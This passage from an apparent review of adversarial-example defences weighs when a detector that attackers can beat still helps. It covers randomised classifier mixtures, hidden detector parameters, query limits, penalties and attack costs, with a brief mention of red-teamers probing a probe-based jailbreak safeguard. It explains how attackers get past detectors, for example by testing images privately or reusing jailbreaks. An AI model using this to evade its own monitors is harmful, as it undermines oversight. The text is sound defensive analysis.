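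The experiments are less convincing than the theory. Pinot and colleagues report 55% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a random mixture of two classifiers, compared with 42% for adversarial training. The mixture uses an adversarially trained classifier for 80% of inputs and a second classifier for the rest. An attacker who ignored the second classifier and reduced the first one's accuracy to 42% would leave the mixture with at most 0.8 × 42% + 20% = 53.6%, even if the second classifier were always right. So unless the first classifier was more robust than the one in the comparison, their adaptive attack did worse than this simple one. Dbouk and Shanbhag note that later work found such randomised ensembles more vulnerable than their designers had claimed. Meunier and colleagues report that mixing classifiers gained just over one point and took at least four times as long to train, and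 they say it is difficult to draw precise conclusions.

### When a beatable detector still helps

An operator may not need a detector that withstands every attack, since real attackers often lack access to the model's weights, can make only a few attempts, or face consequences if caught. How much each of these constraints helps the operator depends on the others.

In the invented game, hiding which layers the detector reads raises the guaranteed detection rate from 20% to 50%. Evidence from real systems is mixed. Transfer attacks often fail on a separately trained network, but they usually got past Metzen and colleagues' detector when the attacker had a copy of the classifier. The case for hiding the detector's parameters is therefore strongest when the classifier is private too.

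Limiting the number of queries should help against some attacks. A detector that catches a random half of all attempts gives very little protection against someone who can keep trying, because ten attempts have a 99.9% chance of at least one success. Attacks that see only the system's decisions also tend to need many queries, so a limit should make them less effective. Red-teamers who could only submit prompts rarely got past Anthropic's probe-based system, though other safeguards also contributed. A limit doesn't stop an attack that transfers on the first attempt. The theory is little help here. Pinot and colleagues present their penalty on the number of altered images as a model of query limits, but it doesn't count the queries an attacker uses to search for one successful image.

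**Penalties for being caught.** Suppose a successful attack is worth V to the attacker, the penalty for being caught is K, and the detector catches a share d of attempts. Attacking is worthwhile only if (1 − d)V > dK. If the detector catches 43% of attacks, as Vashagh and Razavi-Far's does, a penalty of about 1.3 times the value of a successful attack is enough to deter the attacker. If it catches 10%, the penalty must be nine times that value.

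This works only if the detector is hidden. An attacker who has a copy can test each image privately and submit only those that pass, so the 43% never leads to a penalty. Operators also can't punish people for a single flag, because most flags are false when attacks are rare. Repeated flags are better evidence. Suppose the detector flags 40% of an attacker's submissions and 5% of an honest user's (invented figures), and that flags are independent. A rule that suspends accounts with five or more flags in 20 submissions would then catch 95% of attackers and about one honest user in 400. Real flags aren't independent, since a user with a poor camera may trigger them constantly. The rule would therefore probably suspend more honest users than this.

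**Higher attack cost.** *When Should You Defend Your Classifier* (2021) analyses a game in which attacks and defences both cost something. Suppose attacks always succeed against an operator's ordinary classifier and succeed 25% of the time against a robust one. If an attack costs 40% of what a success is worth, the operator can use the robust classifier for a random 80% of inputs. Attacks then succeed 40% of the time, and the attacker breaks even. If the cost falls below 25%, attacking is profitable even when the operator uses the robust classifier for every input.

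Detectors make attacks somewhat harder by forcing attackers to use larger perturbations or more optimisation steps, but this matters little to anyone who can reuse the same adversarial image or jailbreak many times.

The same game gives a rough rule for when a defence is worth its errors. Ignoring running costs, a defence pays if the share of inputs under attack exceeds

a / (a + b)

where a is the accuracy it loses on clean inputs and b is what it gains on attacked ones. For Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier, a is about 5.5 points and b about 43, so more than 11% of inputs would have to be attacks. That assumes all errors do equal harm. If a missed attack does 100 times as much harm as a wrongly rejected image, the threshold drops to about one input in 800.

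An operator can also plan for the detector's eventual failure. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of attacks on machine learning, lists prompt detection of new attacks and frequent retraining among the defences that react to past attacks, and notes that such defences may be more convenient in some applications. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) argues that delaying attacks, noticing them and recovering from them are equally important over time. It also argues that strict models may make it harder to notice successful attacks and collect examples for retraining, because the narrow range of inputs that still work for attackers overlaps heavily with ordinary data.
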